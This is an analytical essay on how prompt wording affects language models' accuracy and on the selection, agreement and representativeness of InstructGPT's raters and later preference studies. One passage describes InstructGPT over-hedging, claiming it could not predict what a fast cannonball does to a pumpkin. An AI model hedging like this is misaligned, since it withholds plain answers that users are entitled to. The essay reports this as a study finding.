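| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Added context | 1.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

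Typos and similar noise hurt all four models, but paraphrases hardly affected any except GPT-5. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Paraphrases written by a language model may also be easier for models to handle than those written by people, because a model tends to put a question into standard language.

The drops overstate a typical user's loss of accuracy because they come from the worst version in each group. The lowest of several noisy scores will usually be below the original score even if the changes have no effect. Typos do seem to lower accuracy, since the two open models in the table generally did worse as the researchers added more typos.

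To see whether individual questions changed from right to wrong, the team split the variation in results into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_D\big(E_P[Y\mid D]\big) + E_D\big[\text{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

Here $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question, and $P$ is the version of the prompt. The first term is the variation between easy and hard questions, and the second is the variation between versions of the same question. If a model gets one question right in all four versions and another right in two of four, the total variance is 0.1875. Of this, 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions and 0.125, or two thirds, comes from the versions.

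By this measure, the version of the prompt accounted for about half the variance in most of the open models and over a quarter in the two commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because the researchers ran each version only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of changing the prompt from random variation between runs.

Hua and colleagues' objection applies more to the results for extra quotation marks than to the losses from typos. Extra quotation marks might lead a model to format its answer differently, which strict scoring could mark as wrong, but a typo is less likely to have that effect. The small effect of paraphrases on three of the models fits Hua and colleagues' view that tuned models handle ordinary rewording well, at least on average.

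By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced their models tested in Brittlebench with much stronger ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four similar prompts. A model gets four attempts at each prompt and passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

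The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but passed only 86% of the families on average. Much of that gap arises because a model must get all 16 attempts right to pass a family. A model with an independent 97% chance on each attempt would do that only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors clustered on particular prompts, some of which they got wrong on every attempt.

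The 86% also doesn't measure wording sensitivity as defined here, because the four prompts in a family test the same skill but can involve different names, images or correct answers. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed every time, and half from prompts it sometimes got right. Errors in reading images made up 73% of the wrong answers. For example, a model might miscount the mugs in one picture because some are partly hidden, which rewording the prompt would not fix.

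Rigid scoring explains few of these failures. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, and another model that checked the answers marked wrong flagged only 3% as potentially correct or defensible. They also kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development, so everyday requests should go wrong less often.

Brittlebench and Humanity's First Exam show that strong tuned models are still inconsistent, but neither compares a tuned model with its base version, so they can't show whether tuning made the models more or less consistent. POSIX makes that comparison, but for open models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 13 billion parameters, which are long out of date.

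### Training models to tolerate rewording

Developers can also train for robustness directly. Sun and colleagues added a loss term that penalised a model when paraphrasing the instruction changed its output probabilities, which improved results modestly. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), compares several later approaches. The simplest is to train on many paraphrases of each instruction. Others add a penalty for inconsistent outputs or push the model's internal representations of paraphrases closer together.

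Sadrieh found that for 57% of the trainable parameters, at least two paraphrases of the same example would have moved the parameter in opposite directions during training. Averaging these changes, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their total size. Sadrieh instead used methods that choose one direction for each parameter and discard conflicting changes.

When all of a model's parameters were trained, this nearly halved the variation between phrasings of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. Training on more paraphrases raised average accuracy the most, but neither it nor the added penalties reliably reduced that variation. As in Hua and colleagues' results, average results can differ from results on individual questions. More than half of the variation for individual examples came from particular combinations of example and phrasing, so a user could seldom avoid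 it by adopting a single phrasing.

### When the request leaves something out

A paraphrase keeps everything in the original request, but people who write prompts carelessly often leave things out. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving mathematics problems into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time to 15 tuned models. Performance fell by an average of 39% compared with giving the full instruction at once.

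When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance. The new wording therefore lowered performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from starting with an incomplete request. The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, gave a full answer too early and stuck with it after the user had supplied the rest.

Newer models may handle this better, and the study did not include base models for comparison. But the study comes closer than any paraphrase test to what people usually mean by careless prompting. InstructGPT's raters could not have seen this problem in the main evaluation, because they judged single answers and the customer never came back with the missing details.

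## Who the raters were and what the held-out raters add

About 40 contractors made the judgments in InstructGPT's main evaluation. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with labelled data. Because OpenAI chose them, paid them and told them what counted as a good answer, their judgments are less independent than an outside evaluator's would have been, even if every rater answered honestly.

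### Hiring people who agreed with the researchers

In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same customer prompt. The researchers had done both tasks themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used these lists to choose a team that covered many areas.

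Ouyang and colleagues looked for raters with at least 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a score of at least 6 out of 7 for writing. These were soft cutoffs, and the researchers made the final choice by judgment. The bar for ranking was fairly high, since OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another only 73% of the time in the earlier work on summaries.

The researchers then trained the new raters, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They revised the instructions during the project as they worked out what they wanted to measure. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes this arrangement as "extension", meaning that the raters extend the designers' judgment. Ouyang and colleagues likewise wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

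InstructGPT's habit of hedging too much may come from the instructions its raters received. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They suspect that raters therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned to do the same, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, new raters with the same instructions might also have rewarded excessive hedging.

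### What 19 survey replies show about the team

OpenAI sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The other seven were each from a different country: Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About 74% of respondents were under 35. About 89% had a university degree, and 37% had a master's. The gender split was nearly even. The percentages for nationality and gender fit 18 answers rather than 19, so one person probably skipped those questions.

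Ouyang and colleagues describe their raters as mostly living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The nationality figures support this only loosely, since Filipinos and Americans gave just 7 of the 18 answers, and Bangladesh is in South Asia, not Southeast Asia. But the survey asked about nationality, and a Bangladeshi rater may live outside Bangladesh.

The team included 18 people from ten countries, so critics who sometimes call such a team homogeneous are wrong if they mean nationality. The raters were more alike in other ways. Most were young and had degrees, and all of them worked in English as online freelancers. OpenAI had also selected them for agreeing with its researchers. A Filipino and an Albanian who both passed that test may rank two answers more similarly than two Americans picked at random, so the range of nationalities is weak evidence that the raters' opinions varied.

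Nineteen replies also leave a lot of room for error. Suppose they were a random draw from a team of 40 that included four people from some particular group. The chance that none of the four replied is:

$$\frac{21}{40}\times\frac{20}{39}\times\frac{19}{38}\times\frac{18}{37} \approx 0.065$$

This chance is above the usual 5% threshold, so a group with no respondents could still have made up a tenth of the team. For a group of five, the chance that none responded falls to 3%. By the same standard, the four Filipino replies are compatible with 5 to 15 Filipinos among the 40.

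The respondents were probably not a random sample of the contractors either. All of them were glad to have done the job, and 17 of the 19 thought the pay was fair, while the other two were neutral. Contractors who disliked the work or had already left may have been less likely to answer a survey from the company that had hired them.

The make-up of the rating team matters more when both models have attempted the task and the choice comes down to tone, length or values than when one model has ignored the instructions. Someone who asked for two bullet points and got three paragraphs of invented news would be dissatisfied in any country.

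### What an agreement rate of 73% means

Raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, plus or minus 1.5 points. Held-out raters, who produced none of it, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, plus or minus 1.3 points. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates "quite high" for such a complex task.

Two people tossing coins to choose between two answers would agree half the time, so 72.6% is less impressive than it looks. A simple model makes it easier to interpret. Assume that every comparison has a common verdict, which each rater independently matches with probability $p$. Two raters agree if both match it or both miss it:

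$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.726)-1}}{2} \approx 0.84$$

Each training rater would then disagree with the common verdict in about one of every six comparisons. Held-out raters would match it with probability $p = 0.87$. If three training raters had judged each comparison, their majority would have matched the common verdict 93% of the time.

The model is too simple in at least one way, because some comparisons are much easier than others. If every rater always had an 84% chance of matching the common verdict, no AI model could win more than about 84% of comparisons, even if its answers were always better. But InstructGPT won 85% against GPT-3. Raters probably agreed more than usual in those comparisons, because GPT-3 so often failed to attempt the task, and less than usual when they ranked similar answers. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found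 in *GDPval*, a later OpenAI test of AI models on professional work, that experts agreed most when judging the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a human's.

Random slips are also not the only possible source of disagreement. All of these teams would have an agreement rate of about 73%:

| How the raters differ | What more raters per comparison would do |
|---|---|
| Everyone makes random mistakes in 16% of comparisons | Cancel most of the mistakes |
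| 16% of raters consistently have the opposite taste to everyone else | Outvote the minority |
| Everyone agrees on 45% of comparisons, and the rest are coin tosses | Show that many comparisons have no clear winner |

We can't tell these teams apart from the agreement rate alone. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no settled opinion when a rating task asks for one, and make one up from cues in the question. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged more mundane things, such as whether an answer followed the request, so random mistakes may explain more of their disagreement, but nobody has the data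 to check.

The data are missing because most comparisons had only one rater. Suppose InstructGPT wins 850 of 1,000 comparisons, each judged by one rater. Everyone might have preferred GPT-3's answer in the same 150 cases, and a better model could fix those answers. The score would be the same if 15% of people would have preferred GPT-3's answer in every comparison, but then a sizeable minority dislikes InstructGPT's answer each time.

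Single ratings also hide disagreement during training. Where raters would have disagreed, the reward model gets one person's judgment as if it were the correct answer, and over many examples it learns something like the raters' average preference. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this average may be the wrong target. For example, they suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. Collecting several ratings per example would also have shown them where no single model could satisfy everyone.

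### Two tests with unfamiliar raters

A model trained on 40 people's rankings could end up pleasing those 40 people and nobody else. OpenAI tested for this in two ways.

The first was to hire the held-out raters, who came from the same two vendors as the training raters but did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT's answers at about the same rate as the training raters did, both on prompts written for InstructGPT and on prompts written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues show this in a chart of win rates against the 175B SFT model, but they don't give the percentages or the number of held-out raters.

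The choice of baseline in that chart makes the result more convincing. The new raters ranked the various tuned models similarly to the original raters, even though the differences between those models are smaller than the difference between InstructGPT and GPT-3, where agreement would be unsurprising.

Nobody selected the held-out raters for agreement, so it is odd that they agreed with each other more than the training raters did. The gap is 4.7 points, with a margin of error of about 2, so it is unlikely to be chance. The held-out raters may have had easier comparisons. Training raters also ranked answers for the reward model, and those answers mostly came from supervised models, so they were probably similar in quality and harder to rank. Whatever the reason, the result counts against the idea that OpenAI got its agreement rate only by screening out dissenters.

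For the second test, the team divided the training raters into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on the rankings of four groups, had it predict the choices of the fifth, and repeated this so that each group was left out in turn. These are the results, with the agreement between training raters for comparison:

| | Correct or matching choices |
|---|---|
| Reward model, raters it had learned from | 72.4% ± 0.4 |
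| Reward model, raters it had not learned from | 69.6% ± 0.9 |
| One training rater and another | 72.6% ± 1.5 |

An appendix to the paper swaps the first two figures, giving 72.4% as the accuracy between groups and 69.6% as the accuracy within them. The main text is correct, because only its version fits the small decrease for unfamiliar raters that the paper describes.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reward model beat that by 22.4 points on the raters it was trained on and by 19.6 points on new raters, so it kept about seven eighths of its advantage. Most of what it had learned was therefore shared across the team. It also predicted a training rater's choice about as well as another rater would have, which is close to the best that could be expected when predicting one person's opinion.

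Together, the two tests make it very unlikely that InstructGPT had only learned the quirks of particular people. They provide much less evidence about people outside this line of work. The raters in the second test had all passed the same screening and followed the same researchers' guidance. The held-out raters had not gone through the screening, but they came from the same vendors and presumably worked from similar instructions. If InstructGPT had learned a taste common to online contractors, or one that the instructions encouraged, neither test would have detected it.

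Raters also had few chances to disagree about values, because only 0.8% of the test prompts (about 26 of 3,196) asked for a moral judgment. Another 11.2% asked for opinionated content, which leaves more room for disagreement, but the paper doesn't report win rates for those prompts separately. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that more work was needed on broader groups of users and on requests where people disagree about what the model should do.

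This limit matters less for the question of careful prompting, because raters don't need particular values to recognise that GPT-3 had not attempted a task. The tests therefore support the general finding that InstructGPT was easier to use. They provide weaker support for its 73% win rate over the SFT model, because both models had usually attempted the task and the raters' taste had more influence.

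### Raters had to guess what customers wanted

Even a perfectly representative team would have faced this problem, because raters judged other people's requests. A shop owner who types "Write a description of a lavender candle" may need 20 words to fit under a photograph, while a rater who doesn't know about the photograph may prefer a rich paragraph. A second rater may make the same wrong guess, so high agreement between raters doesn't show that they understood the user.

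Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip prompts if the task was very unclear or they lacked the expertise to judge it. Raters did sometimes use a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. Skipping unclear prompts makes the ratings more reliable, but it leaves out some of the carelessly written requests that matter most for judging whether effort in prompting helps.

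The customers were also an unusual group. For most of the project, OpenAI took them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks. Many were developers building products for others, so the answers were not always for the person who typed the prompt. The paper gives the example of a customer that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which may not be what those people want.

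The problem persists. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a writer under the pseudonym Katya who took contract work from Mercor, a company that sells training data. On one project, she helped write sample questions, ideal answers and checklists of what made an answer ideal, without learning whose model they were for. On another, she judged conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practising English. She had to decide whether the chatbot's tone suited these users, who might have judged it differently themselves.

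In Anthropic's 2022 study, raters judged replies to their own messages, so they didn't have to guess what the writer wanted. But people paid to chat with a model may ask for different things than customers who have a task to finish.

### What the authors claimed about whose preferences counted

Ouyang and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They write that the raters, the researchers who instructed them, the customers who wrote the prompts, and the way OpenAI had selected those customers all influenced the training data. They say they wanted to show the method could align a model to "an specific human reference group for a specific application", and deny that their raters, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences for everyone. They also doubt that any model could match everybody's preferences at once, and suggest building models that different groups could adapt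 to their own values.

The InstructGPT paper defends the small team on the grounds that the contractors worked on the project full-time, and that 40 people can ask questions in a chat room and get consistent answers, while thousands can't. This is a good reason to use a small team to produce clean training data, but a weaker one for using the same team in the main evaluation, where a sceptic would want to test, among other things, the raters' consistency with the researchers' views.

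The reply is fair, and it refutes the accusation that OpenAI presented 40 contractors as representative of humanity. But the paper is less careful elsewhere. Its abstract presents the method as a way of aligning models "with user intent", though the evaluation measured that intent only through raters' guesses. The 85% figure shows what a trained team preferred on the customers' behalf, so later writers who cite it as what "people" or "users" prefer go further than the study did.

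### Whom developers hire now

Data companies now recruit many more specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for this kind of work. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each, so few contractors can be earning the top rates for full days.

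These workers may be more expert than InstructGPT's raters but not much more typical of users. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes them as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who work extra hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other jobs. Many of them produce training data and never compare finished models, so their pay and credentials are weak evidence of who rated the models in a particular evaluation.

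Screening for a shared standard also remains common. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish models, used raters from its own consortium and outside contractors. It chose the contractors with a test based on the rating tasks, then held group debriefings so that everyone would interpret the guidelines the same way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) instead instructed its raters to follow their own opinions rather than an external standard.

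Despite its limits, the InstructGPT paper gave outsiders enough detail to criticise it. Other developers disclose less than OpenAI did in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, looked for hiring details in Google's Gemini reports. It found a statement that Google considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain" data work, but nothing on how the company screened or trained raters or how many preferences it collected.

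OpenAI's practice has changed a great deal, at least for GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their real work, such as legal documents and sales forecasts. The professionals needed at least four years' experience, had 14 on average, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Other experts from the same occupation then compared the models' work with a human professional's, without labels showing which was which.

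| | InstructGPT, 2022 | GDPval, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 general contractors | Experts in the occupation concerned |
| Source of the tasks | Customers' prompts | Professionals' own work |
| Raters per comparison | Usually one | Three for each piece of work |
| Agreement between raters | 72.6% | 71% |

This design narrows the gap between rater and user. A nurse judging a nursing task knows what the document is for, and the graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and graders wrote down their reasons. OpenAI was testing its own models with experts it had recruited, but a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did best. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because some models had recognisable habits, such as Grok sometimes referring to itself by name.

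The agreement rates in the table are similar but not directly comparable. GDPval gives half credit when one expert declares a tie and another picks a winner. Under that rule, two people choosing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would agree 56% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two options. The GDPval experts also faced a harder task, since the best models' work was often about as good as the professional's. Still, even with years of experience and an hour's study, the experts didn't always agree. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed other experts the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings put GPT-5's work ahead of the human's.

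Careful prompting also improved GPT-5's results with these expert raters. The team wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its files for errors, inspect the layout and avoid unnecessary length, which raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

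## Preference studies with larger and more varied groups

OpenAI's held-out raters came from the same vendors as its training raters, so their ratings could not show what people outside that line of work would have preferred. Several teams have since collected judgments from much larger and more varied groups. A different group could produce different results by judging the same answers differently or by asking models for different things.

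None of these studies reran the comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3. Most compared tuned models with one another, so the raters' taste had more influence on the results.

### Tuned models and American opinion polls

An early study used existing opinion polls instead of new raters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls to nine language models. They compared the results with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, using this score:

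$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_m(q),D_h(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

$D_m(q)$ is how the model divides its probability among the $N$ options for question $q$, and $D_h(q)$ is how a group of people divided their answers. $Q$ is the set of questions. $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving probability two steps along the scale counts twice as much as moving it one step. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

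These are some of the scores for GPT-3 and three tuned models that OpenAI sold through its API:

| Group | GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

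GPT-3's answers were closest to those of moderates and people on low incomes, while the two later tuned models' answers were closest to those of liberals and people on high incomes. Santurkar and colleagues describe OpenAI's whole tuned series as leaning toward liberals and people on high incomes, but text-davinci-001 was still slightly closer to moderates and the lowest income group.

They point out that the groups closest to the tuned models resemble InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They also warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the workforce behind its API models. Reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, since the shift already appeared in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without PPO.

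All three tuned models also scored lower than GPT-3 with every group in the table. The way the score is calculated may explain much of the decline, rather than tuning having made the models less like every group. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four options. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.83, while one that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67. Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, so it would lose points even where it picked the most popular answer.

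The study measured which opinions a model expressed in a multiple-choice poll, not which responses people prefer. A conservative who disagrees with text-davinci-003's answers about gun laws may still prefer its product descriptions to GPT-3's.

### How rankings change with the raters

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked people to judge answers directly. In late 2023, 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models. Each participant typed an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good. They asked each participant for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial.

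Some models' rankings varied widely depending on who was rating. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well on controversial topics but not in the unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the reverse.

Those are among the largest moves across 21 models and several regions, so chance probably contributed. When the team drew random samples of 100 participants, the results were so noisy that the top ten models were hard to tell apart.

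Participants from different backgrounds also raised different subjects. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the links the team tested between identity and topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Some of the differences in ranking may therefore come from the questions people asked.

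No model suited everybody. The model most popular with US participants was their first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. In simulations where a small group chose one model for the whole US sample, models chosen by 100 men tended to suit the sample less well than models chosen by 100 people drawn from all of it.

PRISM's main weakness for this purpose is that its 1,500 participants include few people from any one region. For the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to judge 28 models. The participants covered 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie,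 both overall and on four narrower questions.

Age predicted disagreement best. This is how far a model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank, on average:

| Trait | Average change in rank, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more popular among older participants and ranked first overall.

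If two groups' rankings were unrelated, a model's rank would differ between them by $(28^2-1)/(3\times 28)$, or 9.3, places on average. A change of 2.8 places is therefore noticeable, but young and old people still largely agreed. Rank changes can also exaggerate differences in taste, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a slight difference in preference could move one of them several places.

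The age result matters for InstructGPT because about three quarters of the raters who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35. The conversations in Petrova and colleagues' study were also mostly everyday ones, and an automatic classifier labelled 71.5% of them as requests for information. But participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have tested the models on different things. The study also did not stratify by education or gender and covered only two rich, English-speaking countries.

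All three researchers work at Prolific, which supplied the participants and has a commercial interest in showing that carefully recruited raters are worth paying for. The team has, however, published the data for others to check.

### How much taste people share

Rankings can show that groups differ, but not how much a model would gain by catering to those differences. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this by inviting PRISM's participants back two years later. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which:

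- Llama 3.1 8B as Meta had tuned it
- the same model tuned further on everyone's PRISM ratings
- a version that also learned a separate adjustment for each participant
- a Llama model with a description of the participant added to its prompt

| Model | Chosen first after the opening answers | Rating compared with Meta's version (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with individual adjustments | 31.8% | +5.8 |
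| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Meta's version | 22.0% | n/a |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Tuning on the pooled ratings produced about three quarters of the total gain in rating. A varied group of people therefore shared many preferences, and a model could learn them without knowing who was asking. One shared preference was for longer answers, however, and the pooled version's advantage shrank considerably when the researchers adjusted for length.

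The small benefit of individual tailoring is weaker evidence that people's preferences are alike, because the typical participant in the original study provided only about 19 comparisons, which is very little data for learning one person's taste. A method with more data per person might have found larger differences.

Including the description in the prompt did worse than leaving it out, even though the description took far more text than the learned adjustment. Much of the drop came from this version's shorter answers. Adding relevant information to a prompt therefore doesn't always improve the answer.

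Participants were also not entirely consistent with themselves. They rated and ranked the four conversations, and their highest-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. Some of the apparent disagreement between people must come from this inconsistency.

Kirk and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4o, telling it to play each person based on their profile. The simulated raters ranked the four models in the right order overall. But when they held their own conversations, each simulated rater's favourite matched the real person's only 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer could not have used them to find out which people disagreed with the majority.

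### Candidate answers that are too alike

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot about a bereavement. Some raters would welcome a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, the raters' choices won't show this difference.

The Meta-led study *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that this happens often. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, with four answers to each. The researchers chose three of the answers to represent two opposing values and a balance between them, and the fourth was Llama's default.

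Most of the prompts contrasted traditional values with secular ones, or "survival" values with "self-expression" values. Survival values stress economic and physical security, while self-expression values stress individual autonomy. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the range the models covered.

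That figure probably overstates the mismatch. If the prompts were split evenly between the two contrasts, each participant's position on each contrast was based on about seven choices. Someone choosing at random among a traditional answer (scored 0), a balanced one (0.5) and a secular one (1) would have an average score more than 0.2 from the midpoint about a quarter of the time. The researchers also excluded choices of Llama's default answer from the main analysis, so people who were happy with an ordinary reply counted for less. But noise in the participants' scores can't explain why the models' answers leaned the same way.

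Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found a similar lack of variety in advice. They gave models dilemmas with two possible actions, such as whether a manager frightened of layoffs should admit this fear to an equally worried team. Even when human raters were evenly split, ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. The prompt required the models to choose one option, which may have made them look more decisive than they usually are.

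The reward model's formula shows why more raters can't solve this problem. Suppose a rater's liking for an answer is its general quality, $q$, plus $w$ times $s$. Here $s$ is 1 if the answer mentions faith and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is how much the rater wants it to. The reward model learns only from the difference between two answers:

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2) = (q_1-q_2) + w(s_1-s_2)$$

If neither answer mentions faith, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both 0, so $w$ has no effect on the comparison. Adding more raters, even from every religion, would improve the estimate of quality but not the estimate of $w$.

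Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times at a temperature high enough to vary the wording. The Meta-led team found that this rarely varied the values. It worked much better to have one model write four answers together and tell it to make them represent diverse values. This table shows how often a set of four answers included at least one of each kind:

| Kind of answer | Separate runs | Written together |
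|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 15% | 60% |
| Survival | 30% | 53% |

The researchers then used PRISM's prompts to test what models could learn from each kind of set. Fine-tuning on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved a model towards any of the four values. A model fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both picked the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such data but not whether people would like the outcome.

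Most of the answers that InstructGPT's raters ranked came from supervised models, and nobody has measured how much those answers differed in the values they expressed. A more diverse group of raters would have helped only where the answers differed in ways that group cared about. The final evaluation has the same limit, since a win rate of 85% doesn't measure whether some people would have preferred an answer that neither model wrote.

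### Evidence that demographic differences are small

Taubenfeld and colleagues also collected human judgments for their comparison from 550 raters, mostly in the US and UK. Ten raters judged each of about 2,260 dilemmas, and the team recorded how often each demographic group chose the action that showed a given trait.

The group averages were similar. American and English raters both chose the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men chose it 43% of the time and women 41%. The largest gap between sizeable groups was by age. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups. That gap is small but probably too large to be sampling error, and it fits HUMAINE's finding that age matters most.

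Larger differences on particular dilemmas could cancel out in these averages. The raters were also choosing what a person should do rather than which of two pieces of writing they preferred. Someone may agree with a model's advice and still find the answer too long or too cold.

For *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025), Brown, Atreja and colleagues had three language models label comments and emails for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, then checked how often the labels matched those of individual human annotators. An annotator's gender, race and education made little difference, with estimated probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55. The direction of the differences also varied, as the models matched white annotators more often on offensiveness but non-white annotators more often in one of the toxicity datasets.

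How much the annotators disagreed about an item was a far better predictor. This is partly arithmetic, since a label can match 90% of annotators when they split 90 to 10 over whether a comment is toxic, but only half when they split evenly. The study therefore supports the view that ambiguous items cause problems whoever labels them. It did not directly test whether demographic groups disagreed with one another, and its annotators were not choosing between model answers.

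The evidence for and against demographic differences can be reconciled. People can disagree a great deal while the averages of large demographic groups stay close together, because most of the disagreement is among people of the same age, sex or nationality. Hiring raters by demographic quota would then capture only part of the variety in people's preferences.

### Volunteers and public consultation

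Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. These voters judge answers to their own questions, and no developer hires them or tells them what to value, so the site avoids two of the main weaknesses of OpenAI's evaluation.

But the voters choose themselves. More votes reduce random error without correcting for who votes, so they can make a wrong result look more certain. Suppose 60% of programmers prefer model A to model B, and 40% of everyone else does. If programmers cast 80% of the votes, A wins with 56%, even though only 42% would prefer it in a population that is 10% programmers.

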